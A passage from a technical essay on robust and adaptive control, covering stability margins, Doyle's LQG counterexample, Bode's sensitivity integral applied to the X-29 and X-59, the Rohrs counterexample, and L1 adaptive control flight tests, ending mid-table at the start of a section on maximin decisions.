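The example loop has a peak sensitivity of about 2.5, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 1.67 and a phase margin of at least 23 degrees. Its actual margins are larger. Grauer points out in the NASA paper *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* that good gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low peak sensitivity. Åström and Murray describe a loop that comes within 0.27 of the critical point and oscillates badly after every change of command, even though its gain margin of 266 and phase margin of 70 degrees are both far above any usual requirement.

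Such loops were rare when engineers shaped controllers by hand, because a simple controller has too few adjustable parameters to produce one. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design changes this, because an optimiser choosing from a rich class of controllers can improve both the gain and phase margins while making the loop less able to withstand a combined error. The margins were a useful check partly because nobody was optimising them.

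Testing loops one at a time can also miss instability in a machine with several loops. The military specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote requires engineers to vary one loop while holding the others at their nominal values. In an aircraft, however, a change in speed or altitude alters the effect of every control surface at once. In the paper's small two-channel example, each channel tolerates any increase in gain when tested alone. But with the strong coupling assumed between the channels, the system becomes unstable if a little over 8% of the first channel's command leaks into the second with its sign reversed, which no test of one channel at a time would reveal.

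### The small-gain condition

The margins so far describe errors in the strength or timing of a response that the model includes. Unmodelled dynamics, such as the bending of a part that the model treats as rigid, are harder to describe, but a designer may still be able to say how large their effect could be. Suppose the nominal model is *P* and the real plant is *P*(1 + Δ). The relative model error Δ can take a different value at every frequency, and it is a complex number because it may affect both gain and phase. Let

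$$T(j\omega) = \frac{L(j\omega)}{1 + L(j\omega)}$$

be the closed-loop response, which gives the part of a command at frequency *ω* that appears in the output. If the nominal loop is stable and Δ is itself stable, the real loop is stable as long as

$$|\Delta(j\omega)|\,\cdot\,|T(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega$$

A signal that passes through the model error travels around the nominal loop and returns to the error's input with its size multiplied by |Δ| times |*T*|. The small-gain condition requires this product to be below one at every frequency, so that the signal shrinks on every trip, whatever its phase. The designer therefore needs only a bound on the error's size at each frequency and does not have to know its cause.

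In the example loop, |*T*| peaks at about 2.06 near 1.9 radians per second, where the model must be right to within 49%. At 10 radians per second |*T*| is only 0.019, so the error could be about fifty times as large as the nominal response without making the loop unstable. A designer can therefore leave a lot out of the model if the loop hardly responds at the frequencies where the omissions matter.

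Seiler and his co-authors show why this is useful with Seagate's measurements of many hard disk drives. A simple design model matches all the drives at low frequencies. Above 2 to 3 radians per second (on a rescaled axis, since the real values are proprietary), the drives differ from the model, and from each other, in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough for a controller that works only below that range, but it would not be enough for a faster one.

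This protection reduces performance. Where |*T*| is small, the machine barely follows commands, and feedback does little to suppress disturbances. The condition can also be stricter than a particular machine needs. For any loop, some error of the smallest size that violates the condition will cause instability, and Seiler's paper shows how to construct it. But the machine's real error may have a different phase and be harmless.

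The protection also depends on the bound being valid. Measurements on a hundred drives support a bound for similar drives, but not for one with a new kind of arm. The condition also fails if the real plant has an unstable motion that the nominal model lacks, because Δ is then unstable. Lehtomaki and his co-authors add that a model is usually good only for inputs below a certain size and speed, and that people rarely write those limits down.

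From the 1980s, control theorists built design methods around this condition, under the name robust control. The H-infinity norm of a stable system is its largest gain over all frequencies. In H-infinity design, an engineer multiplies the closed-loop response *T* by a weight *W*(*jω*) at least as large as the expected model error, and a computer searches for a controller that keeps the peak of |*WT*| below one, usually together with a similar requirement on the sensitivity. The structured singular value, μ, deals with errors whose location is known, and 1/μ is the size of the smallest error with the right structure that makes the loop unstable. If an aircraft's mass may be wrong by 10% and one actuator may be slow, treating both as a single error of unknown form would also guard against combinations that can't occur, making the controller more conservative than necessary. Computing μ exactly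 is hard for large problems, so engineers usually calculate upper and lower bounds. Both methods protect against the worst member of an uncertainty set, an idea planners also use when choosing among policies.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Before robust control, many theorists hoped that a controller which was optimal for the nominal model would also tolerate errors in it. There was a good reason for this hope. A linear-quadratic regulator is a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over time. It uses the full state of the plant, meaning all the quantities that determine its future motion, such as the position and speed of each part. In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman proved that for a plant with one input, such a regulator always satisfies

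$$|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1$$

so the loop never comes closer than a distance of 1 to the critical point. The lecture notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derive the margins from this by simple geometry. On the real axis, *L* can't lie between −2 and 0, so the gain can increase without limit or fall by half. Where |*L*| = 1, the nearest that *L* can come to the critical point forms an equilateral triangle with that point and the origin, which gives a phase margin of 60 degrees. These figures hold for every plant and every choice of weights that meets the standard conditions.

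Lehtomaki and his co-authors proved that the guarantee still holds with several inputs if the designer weights the effort of each input separately, but they found an example with coupled weights in which the gain margin can be arbitrarily small. A gain that falls by more than half may also be a problem in practice. Part of their work grew out of a study of depth control for the Trident submarine, where the loop became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit and stopped responding.

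Most machines do not have a sensor for every state, so engineers estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs the nominal model alongside the plant and corrects it with the available measurements. The filter is optimal too, provided the noise has the assumed strength. Combining it with the regulator gives a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. In 1978 John Doyle, then working with Honeywell, showed by counterexample that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

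The plant in Doyle's counterexample has two states, one control input *u* and one measurement *y*:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here *w* is a random disturbance of intensity σ, *v* is measurement noise of intensity 1, and *m* is the gain of the actuator. The designer assumes *m* = 1. The regulator minimises the integral of *q*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² + *u*², where a larger *q* gives tighter control.

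With full state measurement, the optimal control is *u* = −*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The behaviour of the loop then depends on the polynomial

$$s^2 + (mf - 2)\,s + 1$$

and the loop is stable whenever *m* is greater than 2/*f*. For *q* = 1 that means any *m* above 0.47, in agreement with the guarantee.

With the estimator in the loop, the polynomial is of the fourth degree. Let *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ), which plays the same part in the estimator as *f* does in the regulator. The last two coefficients are

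$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + (1-m)\,df$$

and the loop can be stable only if both are positive. The second coefficient gives the condition

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

For *q* = σ = 1, *f* and *d* are both about 4.24, and *m* must be below 1.056. For *q* = σ = 1000, they are both about 33.7, and *m* must be below 1.0009. These conditions are necessary, and a full stability test also gives the lower limits in the table.

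| Controller | Lowest stable *m* | Highest stable *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Full state measurement, *q* = 1 | 0.47 | no limit |
| With estimator, *q* = σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.056 |
| With estimator, *q* = σ = 1000 | 0.973 | 1.0009 |

An actuator 0.1% stronger than specified would therefore make the last loop unstable. Milder settings don't help much. *f* and *d* are always above 4, so *df* is always above 16, and a 6.25% increase in actuator strength is enough to make the loop unstable for any choice of *q* and σ in this example.

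The estimator removes the margin because it contains the nominal model. It predicts the effect of each command on the assumption that *m* = 1, and when the real actuator is stronger, it treats the difference as a disturbance. The regulator then acts on a state that is wrong in a way that depends on its own commands. According to Lehtomaki and his co-authors, the full-state margins still hold at a point inside the controller. They hold at the input of the physical plant only if the estimator has the correct model of the altered plant, which is the one thing the designer lacks. (Adaptive controllers try to learn such a model while they run.)

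The LQG controller accounts for random (aleatoric) uncertainty but assumes that there is no epistemic uncertainty. The designer specifies how strong the disturbances and measurement noise are, and the controller is optimal for those values. It does not account for a wrong actuator gain, which is not random because it shifts the effect of every control action in the same direction.

LQG controllers can have adequate margins, but Doyle's counterexample shows that there is no general guarantee, so engineers have to check each design. They can partly remedy a fragile design by giving the filter a false description of the noise. If the filter assumes a disturbance that enters only through the actuator, with an intensity of 10<sup>12</sup>, the same plant with *q* = 1 tolerates any *m* from about 0.47 to 167 and has a phase margin of 61 degrees. That filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.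 It follows the measurements closely and relies less on its model, so it passes more measurement noise to the actuator.

Even the full-state guarantee can mislead, because it gives the phase margin in degrees and the error may be a delay. With full state measurement and *q* = 1, Doyle's plant stays stable until the loop delay reaches about 0.27 seconds. Raising *q* to 1,000,000 increases the phase margin from 62 to 90 degrees, but a delay of only 1.6 milliseconds then makes the system unstable. This is because the controller now reacts at much higher frequencies, where a short delay uses up many degrees of phase margin. If the likely error is a delay, the designer should measure the margin in seconds.

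### What robustness costs

If a low peak sensitivity is so valuable, one might ask why engineers do not simply demand one at every frequency. Hendrik Bode, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, found the reason in the 1940s. For a loop whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in practically any physical system,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

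where the *p<sub>i</sub>* are the unstable poles of the loop. An unstable pole at *p* means that, without control, a small deviation grows like *e<sup>pt</sup>*. The right-hand side is zero if there are none.

The logarithm of the sensitivity function's magnitude is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. In a loop without unstable poles, the negative and positive parts cancel exactly when integrated over frequency, so any improvement at some frequencies causes an equal deterioration at others. With unstable poles, the deterioration is larger than the improvement. This holds for every stabilising controller.

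The control engineer Gunter Stein made this result famous with his lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989). He compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. In the printed version, Stein (2003) explains that the designer can't spread the amplification very thinly over all the high frequencies, because the loop would have to behave precisely as designed over a huge range of frequencies, and no physical system does. Above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, the model is too poor for the designer to do more than make sure that the response dies away, so all the amplification has to fit below that frequency.

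Stein turned this into a formula that fits on the back of an envelope. Assume that |*S*| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω<sub>1</sub>, the frequency up to which the machine should perform well. It then stays flat at its peak *M<sub>s</sub>* up to the available bandwidth Ω<sub>a</sub>, and beyond that it equals 1. With one unstable pole *p*, Bode's integral becomes

$$\Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M_s = \pi p$$

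The terms in Ω<sub>1</sub> ln *M<sub>s</sub>* cancel, which leaves

$$M_s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right)$$

Peak sensitivity thus grows exponentially with the speed of the instability and with the performance the designer asks for, and it decreases when the model is reliable over a larger range of frequencies. Balancing a stick on one's hand is an example. A shorter stick falls faster, so its *p* is higher, while a person's available bandwidth stays at roughly 10 to 15 radians per second. Stein calculates that the task becomes sharply harder for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

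### The X-29 and the X-59

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, from 1984 to 1992. Its designers deliberately made it unstable, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and works against the lift of the wings. They wanted a slight instability at supersonic speed, but the centre of lift moves as an aircraft slows down, and at some subsonic speeds the X-29 had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second. Flying it by hand at those speeds would have been like balancing a stick one foot long.

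Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and the performance bandwidth at 3. The formula gives

$$M_s = \exp\!\left(\frac{6\pi + 3}{40}\right) \approx 1.73$$

This guarantees a gain margin of about 7.5 decibels, which meets the usual requirement of 6, but a phase margin of only about 34 degrees, which is below the required 45. Guaranteeing 45 degrees at the same performance would require an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, roughly twice what the aircraft had.

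Several design teams worked on the controller with modern optimisation software and argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. Stein, whose employer Honeywell supplied the control hardware and software, thinks that using the optimisation software kept the teams from seeing the limit, and that a short calculation at the start would have prevented the dispute. The X-29 flew only because its engineers got special permission to relax the specification. Unlike the shuttle managers in Feynman's account, they did so openly, and they measured the stability margins in flight. The aircraft completed 374 flights without an incident. Stein suggests as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but for the X-29 it was less than seven times.

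Grauer revisited this analysis because NASA faced a similar problem with the X-59, a supersonic aircraft it is developing to produce a quieter sonic boom. He studied detailed linear models of the X-29 and confirmed that 40 radians per second was a suitable value, but found that Stein had wrongly attributed the limit to fuselage bending and the flight computer's sampling rate. In NASA's documents, the first bending motions appear only at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough. The main limit was an actuator that began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and part of the control law compensated for that lag.

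Stein treated the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that engineers can know before they design a controller. But in the X-29 model that Grauer examined most closely, it was about 25 radians per second with the basic controller, 16 after he added the sensor and the filters, and 40 after he added the compensation. At the concept stage an engineer would probably have used the actuator's bandwidth of 20, and the formula would then have given a peak sensitivity of about 3 and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19 degrees, which would have been too pessimistic. Stein's own figure for peak sensitivity was too optimistic for one of the detailed models, which had a pole of 5.1 and a peak sensitivity of 2.7. That model's phase margin was nevertheless 35 degrees, close to Stein's estimate, because the formula for the phase margin gives only a minimum.

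The X-59's worst unstable pole, at about 3.1 radians per second, is half as fast as the X-29's, which should make the aircraft easier to control. But its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency, around 33 radians per second. It uses the same type of actuator as the X-29, so an engineer who looked only at the hardware might guess an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second. With a performance bandwidth between 1 and 10, Stein's formula then gives a peak sensitivity between 1.5 and 2.2 for the worst pole. Grauer calculated the real peaks at 203 flight conditions and found that they were generally higher. His fitted trend gives about 2.65 at that pole. The estimate from hardware was therefore too optimistic for the X-59, although the same kind of estimate was too pessimistic for the X-29.

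Yet the margins Grauer calculated directly from the X-59 models were acceptable. NASA had started with the general military requirements, which must cover an aircraft's whole service life, and an engineering analysis had then produced lower ones for this aircraft and its mission. He concludes that Stein's formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. He still prefers detailed models, conventional margin calculations and simulations with randomly varied parameters.

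Bode's integral itself is not in doubt. Grauer checked it numerically on one of the X-29 models, and the two sides of the equation agreed to every decimal place shown. The imprecision comes from the simple shape that Stein assumed for the sensitivity and from Ω<sub>a</sub>, an estimate of where the model stops being reliable. Engineers can still use the formula to recognise early that a requirement will be hard to meet and to settle whether a cleverer algorithm would help.

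### When the actuator reaches its limit

All the margins in this section come from linear models, in which a command twice as large produces a response twice as large. Real actuators can move only so far and so fast. Stein points out that a controller with limited authority cannot stabilise an unstable plant from every starting point, because beyond some deviation its strongest correction is too weak to bring the plant back. In his simulation of an X-29 controller with limits on actuator speed, small commands caused a large overshoot that died away. Once the commands were big enough for the actuator to reach its top speed, a very small increase made the aircraft diverge.

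A control surface has a maximum speed, so it falls behind large commands. This adds a delay to the loop that tests with small signals would not show. In Stein's terms, the available bandwidth shrinks as the signals grow, so an aircraft may have its full phase margin in gentle flight and none in a violent manoeuvre.

In February 1989 a prototype of the Saab JAS-39 Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot had only minor injuries. The control hardware apparently worked correctly, and the investigation attributed the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws and tested them again, but in August 1993 a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded.

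## Controllers that correct their model while running

An adaptive controller changes its own gains during operation, based on the difference between the machine's actual behavior and the behavior the designer wants. Saab's engineers, by contrast, corrected the Gripen's control laws on the ground after each crash. Adaptive control is attractive when the nominal model is wrong by an unknown amount, or when the machine changes as it runs. A rocket plane's control surfaces, for example, have far more effect in dense air than at the edge of space. Engineers usually handle this with a table of gains for each speed and altitude, which an adaptive controller is meant to replace.

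### How the gains adjust

Model-reference adaptive control begins with a reference model, a small simulation of the response the designer would like. Let *r* be the command, *y* the machine's output and *y<sub>m</sub>* the output of the reference model. Suppose the plant and the reference model are

$$\dot{y} = -y + 2u, \qquad \dot{y}_m = -3y_m + 3r$$

so the designer wants a machine that responds three times as fast as the plant does by itself. The controller is *u* = *k<sub>r</sub>r* − *ky*, with one gain on the command and one on the feedback. Putting this into the plant equation shows that *k* = 1 and *k<sub>r</sub>* = 1.5 would reproduce the reference model exactly. But the designer does not know the plant's coefficients, only that it is of first order and that a positive input pushes the output up. The controller therefore has to find the gains from the error *e* = *y<sub>m</sub>* −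 *y*:

$$\dot{k} = -\gamma\,y\,e, \qquad \dot{k}_r = \gamma\,r\,e$$

If the command is positive and the output lags behind the reference, *re* is positive and the command gain rises. The constant γ sets how fast the gains adapt.

A short proof shows why this works on the nominal model. Define a quantity *V* that combines the error with the distance of the gains from their ideal values:

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-1)^2 + (k_r-1.5)^2}{\gamma}, \qquad \dot{V} = -3e^2$$

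This adjustment rule is used because it cancels the terms that contain the unknown gain errors. *V* can then never increase, so the gains stay bounded, and the error tends to zero for any bounded command. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proofs of this kind for a wide class of adaptive controllers.

The proof does not say that the gains reach 1 and 1.5. It also fails to cover disturbances. If an unknown force adds a term ε to the equation for the error, then

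$$\dot{V} = -3e^2 + e\,\varepsilon$$

and *V* can grow whenever the error is smaller than ε/3. A controller that is tracking almost perfectly can therefore be moving its gains away from good values.

### The third X-15

An adaptive controller flew long before those proofs existed. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Three were built, and only the third carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

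The MH-96 also compared the aircraft's rotation with a reference response and multiplied the error by a variable gain, but it used a different rule to set the gain. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe how it monitored its output for oscillation at frequencies where instability was likely to begin, around half a cycle per second in their model. It lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, so the gain always stayed close to the highest the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated the X-15 with the MH-96 as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

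On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls as Major Michael Adams climbed through 85,000 feet. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and at its peak altitude of about 266,000 feet it was pointing 15 degrees to the right of its path. The drift resumed, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but was now upside down in a steep dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. According to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the accelerations had already incapacitated Adams, who died in the crash.

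The oscillation in the dive and its effect on the recovery are well established. It is less clear how far the controller was to blame for the loss of control that led to the spin, less than a minute before the oscillation began. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board that investigated at the time found that technical and aerodynamic problems had added to the pilot's workload and that vertigo had contributed. The board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, which suggests that it saw the unnoticed drift in heading as a central problem.

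Dydek and his co-authors give more weight to the controller's role. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb, spun, and developed the limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that all 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

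That conclusion is stronger than the simulation can support. The simulation was done without flight recordings of the crash to compare it with, and the 80% figure is an assumption. It also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the drift or the recovery from the spin. It does show that a sudden fault could have started the sequence without any mistake by the pilot. Long afterwards, NASA's Engineering and Safety Center proposed another review to resolve what *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls lingering questions about how the aircraft's systems failed.

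### The Rohrs counterexample

The proofs of the 1970s seemed to put adaptive control on firmer ground than the MH-96 had. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, tested what they were worth when the nominal model leaves something out. The result, which he published with three colleagues including Gunter Stein, became the field's best-known counterexample. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used the plant and reference model above, but let the real plant contain an extra factor:

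$$\text{assumed: } \frac{2}{s+1} \qquad\qquad \text{real: } \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The extra factor looks harmless because it is heavily damped and about 15 times as fast as the modelled part. At one radian per second, it changes the size of the response by less than half a percent and adds about 7 degrees of lag.

With the assumed plant, negative feedback of any strength is stable, because the closed loop has a single pole at −(1 + 2*k*). With the real plant, the stability of the loop depends on

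$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k$$

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here, 31 × 259 = 8,029 must be larger than 229 + 458*k*, so *k* must stay below about 17. At the limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The simulations started from *k* = 0.65 and *k<sub>r</sub>* = 1.14. If those gains had stayed fixed, the loop would have had a gain margin of 26, far more than any specification in the last section required.

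Rohrs and his colleagues then switched the adaptation on and used the command

$$r = 0.3 + 1.85\sin(16.1\,t)$$

At that frequency the real output lags the command by half a cycle, so it moves down when the command moves up. The adjustment rule raises *k<sub>r</sub>* because the output falls short of the reference. But a higher *k<sub>r</sub>* drives the output further in the wrong direction, which enlarges the error and raises *k<sub>r</sub>* faster. The simulated system became violently unstable within 20 seconds, while the gains were still at values that would have kept it stable if held constant. A check on the gains alone would therefore not have given a warning. A similar command at 8 radians per second, where the lag is smaller, caused no instability.

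A designer can keep commands away from a dangerous frequency, but disturbances are harder to avoid, and they cause trouble at every frequency. The simplest case has no command at all and a constant error *d* in the measured output. The reference is then zero, *e* equals −*y*, and the rule becomes *k̇* = γ*y*². A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. Feedback reduces the measured output to *d*/(1 + 2*k*), and with γ = 1

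$$\dot{k} = \left(\frac{d}{1+2k}\right)^2$$

From 0.65, the gain takes about 7,200/*d*² seconds to reach 17. Rohrs and his colleagues simulated *d* = 3, which gives about 800 seconds, and the system became unstable after a long quiet period. A smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it; with *d* = 0.3, it would take about 22 hours.

As the gain rises, the remaining error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1, so an operator who watched only the error would think the controller was learning well until shortly before it failed.

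The general cause is that part of the adaptation rule multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, the product usually has a constant part, and its integral grows without limit even though the signals stay small. The proofs ruled this out under the assumption that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (its number of poles minus its number of zeros). With that knowledge, the designer could arrange a loop whose phase lag never exceeded 90 degrees, but no physical system meets that condition at high frequencies.

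In an earlier version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the algorithms could not be used in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the published version, they say only that instability is likely if engineers implement the algorithms exactly as described in the literature. They would not consider using them unless something else could guarantee stability, such as a switch to a known stable backup.

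### Learning from uninformative data

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but thought the argument from unlimited gain missed part of the problem. A controller cannot determine its gains reliably unless the input varies enough, a condition known as persistent excitation.

In the example, the output under a constant command settles at the right value whenever *k<sub>r</sub>* = *k* + 0.5. Gains of *k* = 1 and *k<sub>r</sub>* = 1.5 satisfy this, as do *k* = 17 and *k<sub>r</sub>* = 17.5. The controller has one equation for two unknowns, and any disturbance can push the gains along the line of solutions into its unstable part. A sinusoidal command supplies a second equation. Åström argued that unmodelled dynamics then cause no difficulty, provided the frequency is low enough for the model to be good and the amplitude is large enough to outweigh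 the disturbances.

When nobody can choose the command, he suggested monitoring the excitation and, if it is too weak, either adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". However, test signals disturb the machine, and the controller cannot adjust to changes in the plant while adaptation is off.

Rohrs and colleagues credit the control theorist Brian Anderson with the idea of using excitation as a remedy. With enough excitation, the nominal adaptive system converges exponentially, which lets it withstand some model error, though they warn that the amount of error may be extremely small. Excitation at the wrong frequency also does harm, as the command at 16.1 radians per second did even though it was varied enough by the usual measure.

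Anderson also studied bursting, a pattern that occurs when excitation is missing. The gains drift during a long quiet period until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation is rich in information, so it can drive the gains back to good values, and the loop settles again. An adaptive system may therefore pass a long test, then fail briefly and recover, even though the plant has not changed.

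### The standard repairs

Control engineers have since modified the adjustment rule in several ways. A dead zone stops the adaptation while the error is small enough that a disturbance could explain it. Leakage adds a term −λ*k*, which constantly pulls the gain back towards zero. Projection keeps the gain within limits the designer set in advance. The table applies each modification to the constant disturbance in the Rohrs example, using the equation for slow drift above.

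| Rule | Gain *k* when *d* = 3 | Disturbance that still causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | passes 17 after about 800 seconds | any, given time |
| Dead zone, no adaptation below an error of 0.3 | stops at 4.5 | above about 10 |
| Leakage, λ = 0.1 | settles at 2.5 | above about 46 |
| Projection, *k* at most 10 | stops at 10 | none |

Each repair depends on a number that is not in the nominal model. A designer who trusted that model, 2/(*s* + 1), would conclude that every gain is safe and have no reason to limit the gain to 10. If the unmodelled part were half as fast, the loop would become unstable at a gain of 9.6, and projection with a limit of 10 would hold the gain at an unstable value. The dead zone likewise needs a bound on the disturbance.

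With these repairs, the controller is also no longer guaranteed to track perfectly, as it was in the original proof. Leakage pulls the learned parameters towards zero, and when the error is small, nothing opposes that pull, so the controller loses what it has learned. A variant called e-modification makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as tracking improves.

In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen calculates how much tracking accuracy an adaptive controller loses in exchange for robustness. His rule adds a damping term of strength ν. As the adaptation becomes very fast, the controller approaches an ordinary fixed one with a feedback gain of 2/ν. On the Rohrs plant, it becomes stable when ν exceeds 0.117, which corresponds to a limiting gain below about 17. Choosing ν = 0.426 gives a phase margin of 45 degrees,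 but the output then settles at only 90% of a constant command.

A second example in the same paper has an unstable plant. With fast adaptation, the standard rule fails if there is a delay of 0.002 seconds in the loop. Nguyen's rule tolerates a delay of 0.28 seconds, but the output settles at 1.5 when the command is 1. Nguyen could calculate these figures exactly because he knew the complete plant, including the part the controller's designer is assumed not to know. In practice, a designer would have to choose ν for a range of possible plants.

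### L1 adaptive control in flight

L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed in the 2000s, tries to make fast adaptation safe by limiting what reaches the actuator. A predictor runs the reference model alongside the plant. The controller lumps every difference between the two into one unknown signal and adjusts its estimate *ẑ* of that signal very quickly, so that the predictor keeps matching the measured output. It then subtracts the estimate from the command, but only after a low-pass filter *C*(*s*) has removed the fast part:

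$$u(s) = r(s) - C(s)\,\hat{z}(s)$$

The estimate may jump about, while the correction stays within frequencies where the designer trusts the model. The stability guarantee requires a certain transfer function *H*(*s*) to be stable and

$$\lVert H(s)\,(1 - C(s)) \rVert_{L_1}\,\ell < 1$$

where the norm measures the largest output that a bounded input can produce, and ℓ limits how steeply the unknown disturbance may grow with the output. This closely resembles the small-gain condition, and *H* contains the real plant. The designer must therefore still know enough about the plant to check the inequality for every form it might take.

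Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, tested the Rohrs problem in flight. They added adaptive controllers to the autopilot of a small unmanned aircraft and inserted an artificial lag into its turn-rate response that delayed the output by half a cycle at 1.6 radians per second. They set the L1 filter's bandwidth to 0.6 radians per second and tuned both controllers to withstand a delay of about 0.15 seconds.

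In ground simulations with the flight hardware, the standard controller followed slow commands well. At 1 radian per second it produced a burst lasting about 20 seconds, with turn commands of up to 100 degrees per second, and then recovered. At 1.6 radians per second it became unstable. It also became unstable in flight, where only the autopilot's built-in limits kept the aircraft safe. Even without the artificial lag, the controller's gains slowly diverged.

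The version with e-modification stayed stable in flight but couldn't follow even the constant part of the command. The L1 controller also stayed stable and followed the constant part, but not the oscillation, which was too fast for its filter. In one flight, the team let the standard controller go unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

In another set of simulations, the left aileron jammed. The L1 controller regained its normal performance in 15 seconds. The standard adaptive controller took about 20 seconds and became unstable when the aileron was freed. The autopilot without any adaptive controller also recovered almost fully in about 20 seconds. For this fault, the L1 controller was therefore about five seconds faster than ordinary feedback, while the standard adaptive controller was no faster and added a risk of instability.

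The flights are good evidence that L1 avoids the failure Rohrs found, at least for this aircraft and this lag. However, Hovakimyan and Cao co-wrote the paper. The team also tuned the competing controllers by trial and error, and says that more tuning might have improved those controllers' tracking. In one flight, turbulence pushed the L1 estimate against its limits, causing about three seconds of small oscillations.

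How much L1 learns is also open to question. If the adaptation is fast enough to keep the predictor equal to the measured output, the estimate is the current difference between the reference model and the plant, and the controller acts like a fixed linear filter. Nguyen's rule has a similar limit. In both cases the robustness comes from a quantity the designer chose beforehand, much like the available bandwidth in Stein's analysis of the X-29.

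### When a neural network supplies the signals

In the examples so far, each adapted gain multiplies a measured signal or the command. It can also multiply the output of a neural network. Developers train the network beforehand on data from many conditions, and during operation the controller adjusts only the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* of the last layer. If φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) are the features that the network computes from the machine's state *x*, the basic rule has the same form as before, apart from a sign that depends on how the correction enters the loop:

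$$\dot{w}_i = \gamma\,\varphi_i(x)\,e$$

The proof with *V* still holds if some fixed set of weights would reproduce the missing forces exactly. With a network fitted to past data, such weights almost never exist, and the part of the forces that the network can't reproduce acts like the disturbance ε. If leakage or projection keeps the weights bounded, a designer may then be able to prove that the error stays within a band whose width depends on the largest ε. The training data may support an estimate of ε for conditions like those of the training flights, but distribution shift can make that estimate too low. The proof also assumes that the actuators respond instantly and without limits, unless the designer models them.

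Excitation becomes harder to provide as the number of weights grows. If a drone hovers in still air, its state and features are constant, so a controller whose correction depends on 50 weights has one equation for 50 unknowns. The weights can drift in 49 independent directions without changing the error, and the drift may affect the error only when the drone turns or the wind rises.

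## Choosing well across a set of models

An adaptive controller looks for the right model while it runs. When a decision comes only once, or collecting the data would be dangerous, the designer can instead specify a set of models that might be true, called the uncertainty set, and look for a decision that is acceptable under all of them. H-infinity design does this for feedback loops, and the same idea works for almost any kind of decision. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which models to include.

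### The maximin rule

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for people who don't know the state of the world. They judge each action by its worst result and take the action whose worst result is best. If *x* is the action, *u* a model from the uncertainty set *U*, and *f(x, u)* the payoff, the maximin rule is

$$\max_x \,\min_{u \in U} f(x,u)$$

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 with an estimated probability of 0.7 and otherwise nothing. If that estimate is right, the risky action's average reward is 7. But if the true probability could be anywhere within ε of 0.7, the average reward could be as low as 10(0.7 − ε), or 7 − 10ε, which drops below 5 once ε exceeds 0.2.

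| Allowed error ε | Worst average payoff of the risky action | Maximin choice | Average payoff if the probability is 0.7 | Average payoff if it is 0.4 |
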